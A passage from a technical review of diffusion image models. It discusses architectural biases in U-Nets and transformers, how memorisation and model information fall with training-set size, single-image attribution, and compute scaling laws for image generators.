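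The third test rearranged the pixels of every face in the same scrambled order. Scrambling leaves the dimension d, the intrinsic dimension k, and the smoothness of the density unchanged, so the worst-case and manifold theories predict the same sample complexity as for ordinary faces. The network denoised the scrambled faces much worse. The number of samples a network needs must therefore depend on whether its architecture suits the data, as well as on the distribution's general properties.

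Kadkhodaie and colleagues don't define their bases mathematically. They suggest that the waves come from convolution, whose natural patterns are sine waves, and that the adaptation to contours comes from the network's nonlinear steps. So far no theorem derives the number of training images needed from the network's preference for these bases.

### Architectures with other preferences

Transformers don't seem to share the preference for waves. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2026) reports that An and colleagues (2025) analysed diffusion transformers in a similar way and found no obvious regularity in the transformers' patterns. An and colleagues studied the attention layers instead.

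Floros and colleagues looked for preferences that exist before training. They generated outputs from a million randomly initialised networks of each architecture and computed the directions in which those outputs varied most and least. These directions were wave patterns for a U-Net, which supports the idea of harmonic bases, but not for a transformer. Many of the transformer's directions had exactly the same variance, especially when it divided the image into larger blocks. Floros and colleagues interpret this as a sign that transformers have weaker preferences.

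They then trained networks on 10,000 images of 16 by 16 pixels that varied in only one direction. Both architectures best learned the directions in which their untrained outputs varied least. For the U-Net, these were high frequencies, contrary to the common view that neural networks learn low frequencies more easily.

These differences are compatible with the close match between U-Nets and transformers early in training. An architecture's biases matter most where the data allow several solutions, and the coarse statistics of 10,000 photographs allow few.

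A final experiment raises some doubt about how well U-Nets suit photographs. Floros and colleagues rotated image datasets in pixel space so that the directions of greatest variation became the ones a U-Net learns best. The rotation loses no information, since it can be undone after generation. On digits, faces and CIFAR-10, U-Nets trained on the rotated data had a lower sliced Wasserstein distance than those trained on the original images. Many samples from the network trained on the original digits contained no digit.

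However, the networks were small and trained on only 10,000 images. Wasserstein distance also isn't expected to correlate with visual quality, as Floros and colleagues point out, so the experiment doesn't show that rotating the data would make photographs look better.

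## How error and copying scale with dataset size on images

Capacity, training time and locality each explain part of why image models produce new images, but none predicts how often a given network will copy, or how good its images will be, after training on a given number of photographs. To predict these, one can train many small models, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate. Pai, Stančević and colleagues did this in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* by measuring how strongly a model's output depends on its training set.

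### What one image reveals about its model

Imagine many networks with the same architecture, each trained on its own random sample of n photographs. One of them generates an image, and an observer who knows all the networks has to guess which one it was. If the networks copy their training sets, the image gives the answer away. If they have all learned the same distribution, it is no help. Model information is the mutual information between the image and the network that generated it, which equals

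the average over networks of KL(q_A ‖ q̄),

where q_A is the distribution of one network's images and q̄ is the average of these distributions over all possible training sets.

Model information is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. If there were only two networks and they never produced the same image, model information would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. With infinitely many possible training sets, it has no upper limit, and it is infinite for networks that only copy their training images. Pai and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the generated images to keep the value finite.

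Mutual information is usually very hard to estimate for images, but diffusion models offer a shortcut. If each learned score matches the distribution its network generates, model information is exactly

∫ E‖score of one network − score of q̄‖² σ dσ,

starting from the small noise level. This has the same form as the bound of Song and colleagues, with q̄ in place of the true distribution.

Four networks per setting were enough. The average of two estimates q̄, and the other two are compared with it. The split is needed because comparing two networks with their own average can't give more than 0.69 nats. Errors in estimating q̄ can only raise the result, so the method tends to overestimate. On images of clothing, using four networks instead of ten raised the estimates by 7% on average and hardly changed the shape of the curve.

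### Where the 1/n law comes from

Pai and colleagues derived their formula from a linear model like Maillard and Goldt's, but without the hidden factor. The data are Gaussian with variance 1 in all d directions, and the fitted model is a Gaussian with the covariance of its n training samples.

Averaged over training sets, the generated samples have variance 1 in every direction. A single fitted model has slightly wrong variances λ in its own d principal directions. The entropy of a Gaussian contains half the log of each variance, so when n is well above d, model information is approximately

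−½ × (sum of log λ over the d directions), averaged over training sets.

Write λ = 1 + δ, so that log λ is about δ − δ²/2. The errors δ average to zero, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives d/n for the average of δ². Each direction therefore contributes d/(4n), and all of them together contribute

d²/(4n).

Counting parameters gives the same result. A covariance matrix has about d²/2 separate entries, and estimating each one from n samples adds about 1/(2n) to the KL divergence. This is also why learning an arbitrary Gaussian takes a number of samples proportional to d².

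When n is below d, the fitted covariance is zero in d − n directions. Each of these contributes about log(1/σ), where σ is the small noise added to the samples. With σ = 0.01, the formulas give:

| n/d | Model information per dimension (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.0025 |

In real networks the transition is more gradual, spanning more than a tenfold range of n. To reproduce this, Pai and colleagues assumed that the data consist of independent groups of directions, each behaving like a small linear model that stops memorising when n reaches the size of the group. The group sizes vary around a typical value, n_c(P), which grows as a power of the number of parameters, P. Assuming these groups gives the curve the right shape, but the study doesn't identify them in any network.

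The formula also needs a floor because the estimate stays above zero even when all four networks train on the same images. This happens because their random initialisations differ and the estimator is biased. With the floor, the formula has nine fitted parameters.

### Copying and image quality on ImageNet

The main experiment used ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, so d = 12,288. Pai and colleagues trained U-Nets of four sizes on 12 training-set sizes from 10 to 100,000 images, with four networks per setting, for 192 in total. The law matched the measured model information with a typical error of about 12%.

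They counted copies using the ratio test with a threshold of 1/3. With ten training images, 84% to 89% of the output was copies. The copying rate was one half near n_c(P)/4 and dropped below 1% just above n_c(P). The last column is calculated from their results:

| Parameters | Fitted n_c(P) | Images at which half the output is copies | Parameters per stored number at n_c(P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million | 350 | 91 | 1.6 |
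| 20 million | 511 | 143 | 3.2 |
| 44 million | 673 | 175 | 5.3 |
| 83 million | 836 | 184 | 8.1 |

A network with 12 times as many parameters had an n_c(P) only 2.4 times as large. n_c(P) grew as P^0.345, roughly in proportion to the network's width. This growth is much slower than in the Gaussian-mixture model of Buchanan and colleagues, where capacity is proportional to P. A fixed number of parameters per pixel value is therefore only a rough guide to when copying stops.

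These values of n_c(P) also depend on how long the networks trained. With up to about 6,400 images, every network took 10,000 training steps, whatever its size. On CIFAR-10, the largest network copied 61% of the time with 710 images, after about 1,800 passes through them. The basic network of Gu and colleagues copied just as often with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, but after 40,000 passes. Copying begins later in training for larger datasets, so longer training would probably have raised n_c(P).

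For the largest network on CIFAR-10, image quality worsened and then improved as n grew. FID rose from 30.6 with 710 images to 89.2 with 2,900, when the network had almost stopped copying. It then fell to 23.1 with 6,500 images and 7.8 with all 50,000.

As long as a network copies, a larger training set lowers FID because the stored images cover more of the true distribution. When the dataset is just large enough to stop copying, the images are new but blurred. They become both new and sharp only with more data. This effect of dataset size is separate from the rise and fall of FID during a single training run. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GANs, where people rated the images worst at intermediate dataset sizes. A developer who quadruples a small dataset to prevent copying may therefore get worse images until they add more data.

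### Testing the decay and the forecasts

Under the law, model information falls towards its floor as 1/n when n is well above n_c(P). The exponent of −1 comes from the linear model and was not fitted, so it needs a separate check. Pai and colleagues measured the floor by training networks on all 1.27 million ImageNet images. After subtracting the floor from the model information, they found exponents between −0.91 and −1.02 for training sets of 4,000 to 40,000 images.

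This agreement depends on knowing the floor. Another formula, with a free exponent, had a typical error of about 15% in the main fit, not much worse than the first formula's 12%. But its exponent was −0.15, and its estimate of the floor was off from the measured value by a factor of about 11. Without the networks trained on the full dataset, the two formulas would have been much harder to tell apart.

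Pai and colleagues also fitted the law to the three smaller networks and forecast the results for the largest one. They predicted FID from model information and network size:

| Training images | Model information: forecast | Measured | FID: forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,219 | 1,098 | 58.2 | 59.9 |
| 16,000 | 357 | 395 | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| 100,000 | 247 | 240 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
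| 250,000 | 235 | 221 | 33.5 | 28.5 |

The last row lies outside the fitted range in both network size and dataset size. Model information was within 7% of the forecast and FID within 15%. As predicted, the networks produced no detectable copies.

The 7% figure is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. Networks of this size that all trained on the full dataset still had an estimated model information of 218 nats, so only about 3 of the 221 nats came from differences between training sets, and the forecast mostly tested the floor. The FID forecast was a more demanding test, and its errors grew at the two largest sizes, where the networks did better than predicted. Extrapolating the formula to hundreds of millions of images would be risky.

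Copying was easier to forecast, and the predicted copying rate for the largest network was off by about two percentage points on average across four datasets. Forecasts of model information were poor near the transition. At 630 ImageNet images, the forecast was 31,700 nats and the measured value was 20,100.

Pai and colleagues also proved that low model information limits copying. A model's expected copying rate can exceed the rate at which q̄ produces copies of the same training set by at most √(1 − e^(−I)), where I is the model information. For I = 0.01, that is 10 percentage points. But they measured 200 or more nats on ImageNet, where the bound is essentially 100 percentage points, so the theorem gives no useful limit for these networks. The link between model information and copying is empirical but strong, with a correlation of 0.93 across the 48 settings.

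### Why the minimax rate doesn't contradict this

For images of this size and a density with bounded slope, the worst-case KL error falls as n^(−0.00016), so ten times as much data would lower it by 0.04%. In the ImageNet experiments, the same increase in data removed about 90% of the model information above the floor.

Both can hold because they describe different parts of the error. If p is the true distribution, with the same small noise added to every distribution, then

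average of KL(q_A ‖ p) = model information + KL(q̄ ‖ p).

The KL divergence here is from the model distribution to the true one, the reverse of earlier sections. The last term is the error that all the networks share, like the squared bias of their denoisers. The 1/n law covers only model information, not the whole error that minimax theory concerns.

Likewise, in the proof by Oko and colleagues, the squared estimation error of a network of fixed size falls as 1/n. The minimax rate is slow because reducing the approximation error requires a larger network, which needs more data.

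The rippled densities from the lower bound would probably show the same split between agreement and accuracy. Two U-Nets trained on separate samples of rippled static could both generate plain static, in which case they would agree closely even though both had missed every ripple.

The error that the networks share is unknown for photographs, but FID suggests it is still substantial at 250,000 images. The largest network had an FID of 28.5, compared with 5.3 between two separate sets of real photographs. The choice of training images accounted for only about 3 nats of model information, so most of this gap probably comes from shared error.

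More data can also reduce shared errors. In the linear theory of Wang and colleagues, a small training set pulls every model towards the average image, and this effect weakens as n grows. That may be why FID kept falling between 100,000 and 250,000 images, when model information was already near its floor. How fast the shared error falls with n is unknown.

### Leaving out one image

Model information compares networks trained on entirely different samples. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, instead measured the effect of removing one training image. For each generated image, they recorded the largest change that omitting any single training image could cause with the random noise held fixed.

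Retraining a model once for every omitted image would take far too much compute. Dai and Gifford instead trained several component models on different subsets of the data and averaged their denoised images. Each training image is in the same number of subsets, but no two images are in the same combination of subsets. Dropping every component that trained on a given image therefore still leaves at least one component that trained on each other image. If each image is in 10 of 20 subsets, there are 184,756 possible combinations, so 20 components could in principle be enough for the 162,770 images in their largest training set.

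They built 24 such ensembles from seven image datasets, with 256 to 162,770 training images. On average, this largest change fell as a power of the number of training images. The power law fitted well for changes in pixels (R² = 0.85) and less well for changes in meaning, measured with an image-recognition network (R² = 0.59). The influence of a person or an artist, measured by omitting all the images of that person or all the works by that artist, also fell as the number of training images grew.

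Several other explanations were possible, and Dai and Gifford tested the main ones:

- The ensembles might behave differently from ordinary models. They therefore trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving out a different image each time. Single images again had less influence with 1,024 training images than with 256.
- One image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They divided the digits into 96 groups and omitted a whole group at a time, so the omitted share stayed the same. The influence still fell between 256 and 8,192 images.
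- In most of the experiments, networks trained on small datasets saw each image more often. With equal numbers of passes, the influence still fell between 10,627 and 162,770 faces.

The last two results are especially useful here, because they show that the number of different images matters in its own right.

A close match between a generated image and a training image also becomes weaker evidence of influence as n grows. One ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a landscape whose nearest match was a painting by Thomas Jones. After Dai and Gifford omitted all of Jones's work, the ensemble generated almost the same landscape.

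They conclude that attributing an output of a current large model to one image, person or artist is practically impossible. This does not hold for every output, since they acknowledge that even models trained on about a billion images occasionally copy a training image.

Even if each image has little influence on a model, the training set as a whole can have more, so two models trained on different sets could still differ noticeably. For comparison, leaving one number out of an average of n numbers changes the average by about 1/n, but drawing an entirely new sample of n numbers changes it by about 1/√n. With 10,000 numbers, the second change is 100 times as large.

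### Different images, repeated images and compute

Commercial image models train on far more data than any of these experiments used, but studies at that scale rarely vary only the number of different images. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), an early example, combined two collections of captioned images. The larger model, SDXL, reached a given prompt-matching score 2.5 times faster on the combined data than on one of the collections. The combined data also had synthetic captions, so the gain can't be attributed to the number of images alone.

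Later studies followed the practice of language-model research and looked for scaling laws in compute. Training a diffusion transformer with P parameters on D tokens, the blocks into which it divides images, takes about

C = 6PD

arithmetic operations. D counts every token the model processes, so an image counts again each time it is repeated.

Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, trained text-to-image models with up to a billion parameters, using 108 million captioned images. For the best choice of P and D at each budget, they found

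loss ∝ C^(−0.027) and FID ∝ C^(−0.234).

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 6% and FID by 42%. The scaling laws for loss and FID were fitted at budgets of up to 6 × 10^18 operations, and they accurately predicted both measures for a model trained with 250 times as much compute.

The laws don't isolate the effect of data. The best P grew as C^0.568 and the best D as C^0.432, so a tenfold increase in D goes with a model about 21 times as large. FID falls by 71% along this path, but the formula can't separate how much of the drop comes from the data and how much from the larger model. In most of the runs, the model also saw each image only once, so using more images meant training for longer.

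Liang and colleagues also found a power law in the loss on ImageNet, which has a limited number of images. But their main measure is the training loss, which keeps falling when a model memorises its training set. They leave a systematic study of limited data to future work.

*Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using compute budgets of up to 10^22 operations. The lowest loss for a given budget came at about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. Training a model on twice the optimal number of tokens for its size gave a loss less than 0.5% higher than that of the best model for the same compute. Training on too few tokens raised the loss much more.

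At their resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, an image has 1,024 tokens, so 200 tokens per parameter means one image for every five parameters. If no image repeats, a billion-parameter model would train on about 195 million images. It would have fewer than 0.00001 parameters for each brightness value in its training set, whereas the networks that copied heavily without unique labels had at least one. Such a model could store only a tiny fraction of its images, even allowing for how well images compress.

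Chickering and colleagues found that the number of training tokens per parameter that makes the best use of a compute budget rose from 165 for images of 256 by 256 pixels to 247 for images of 768 by 768. Each of the larger images has nine times as many tokens, so the optimal number of images per parameter fell by a factor of six. This does not confirm the prediction of Hunt and colleagues that larger images need little more data, because the study did not look for the smallest number of images from which a model can learn the distribution.

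The optimum also depends on the quality metric. The amount of data should grow faster than model size to minimize FID, but more slowly than model size to maximize CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its caption.

The main studies in this section vary different things:

| Study | Different images | Passes through the data | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pai and colleagues | 10 to 100,000 in the main fit | 200 to 10,000 | Number of images and network size, separately |
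| Dai and Gifford | 256 to 162,770 | Varied, with a test at equal passes | Number of images |
| Liang and colleagues | 108 million available | Usually one | Compute, model size and tokens processed |
| Chickering and colleagues | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | Compute, model size and tokens processed |

Only the experiments by Pai and colleagues and by Dai and Gifford show the effect of adding distinct images to the training set. The other two studies show how to allocate compute when images are plentiful.

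### Likelihood on unseen images

Autoregressive models allow a more direct measurement of the whole error, because they assign an exact probability to every image. The average negative log-probability of unseen images is

entropy of p + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so any improvement on unseen images reduces the KL divergence by the same amount. This divergence includes the part that models trained on different samples share.

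Henighan and colleagues extended scaling laws from language to other autoregressive models in 2020. According to Liang and colleagues, this early work showed that performance improved predictably with both model size and the amount of data. Chickering and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues (2025) found that models which generate images pixel by pixel use compute most efficiently at about 200 to 400 tokens per parameter. That is close to the optimum for diffusion models, so the need for so much data seems to come more from images than from the diffusion method.

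Diffusion models can also provide likelihoods through the deterministic sampler. Liang and colleagues computed them for 10,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset their models had not trained on, and again found a power law in compute. Some of the remaining error reflects the difference between COCO's distribution and that of the training data.

None of these curves gives the KL divergence itself, because nobody knows the entropy of photographs. Researchers usually estimate this entropy by fitting a constant that the loss approaches as models and datasets grow. *Chimera* (2026), for example, models the diffusion loss as a constant plus one power-law term for model size and another for the amount of training data. The constant is meant to be the loss of a perfect model. But if models of every size in the study failed to learn the same feature of the data, the constant would also include the resulting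 error.
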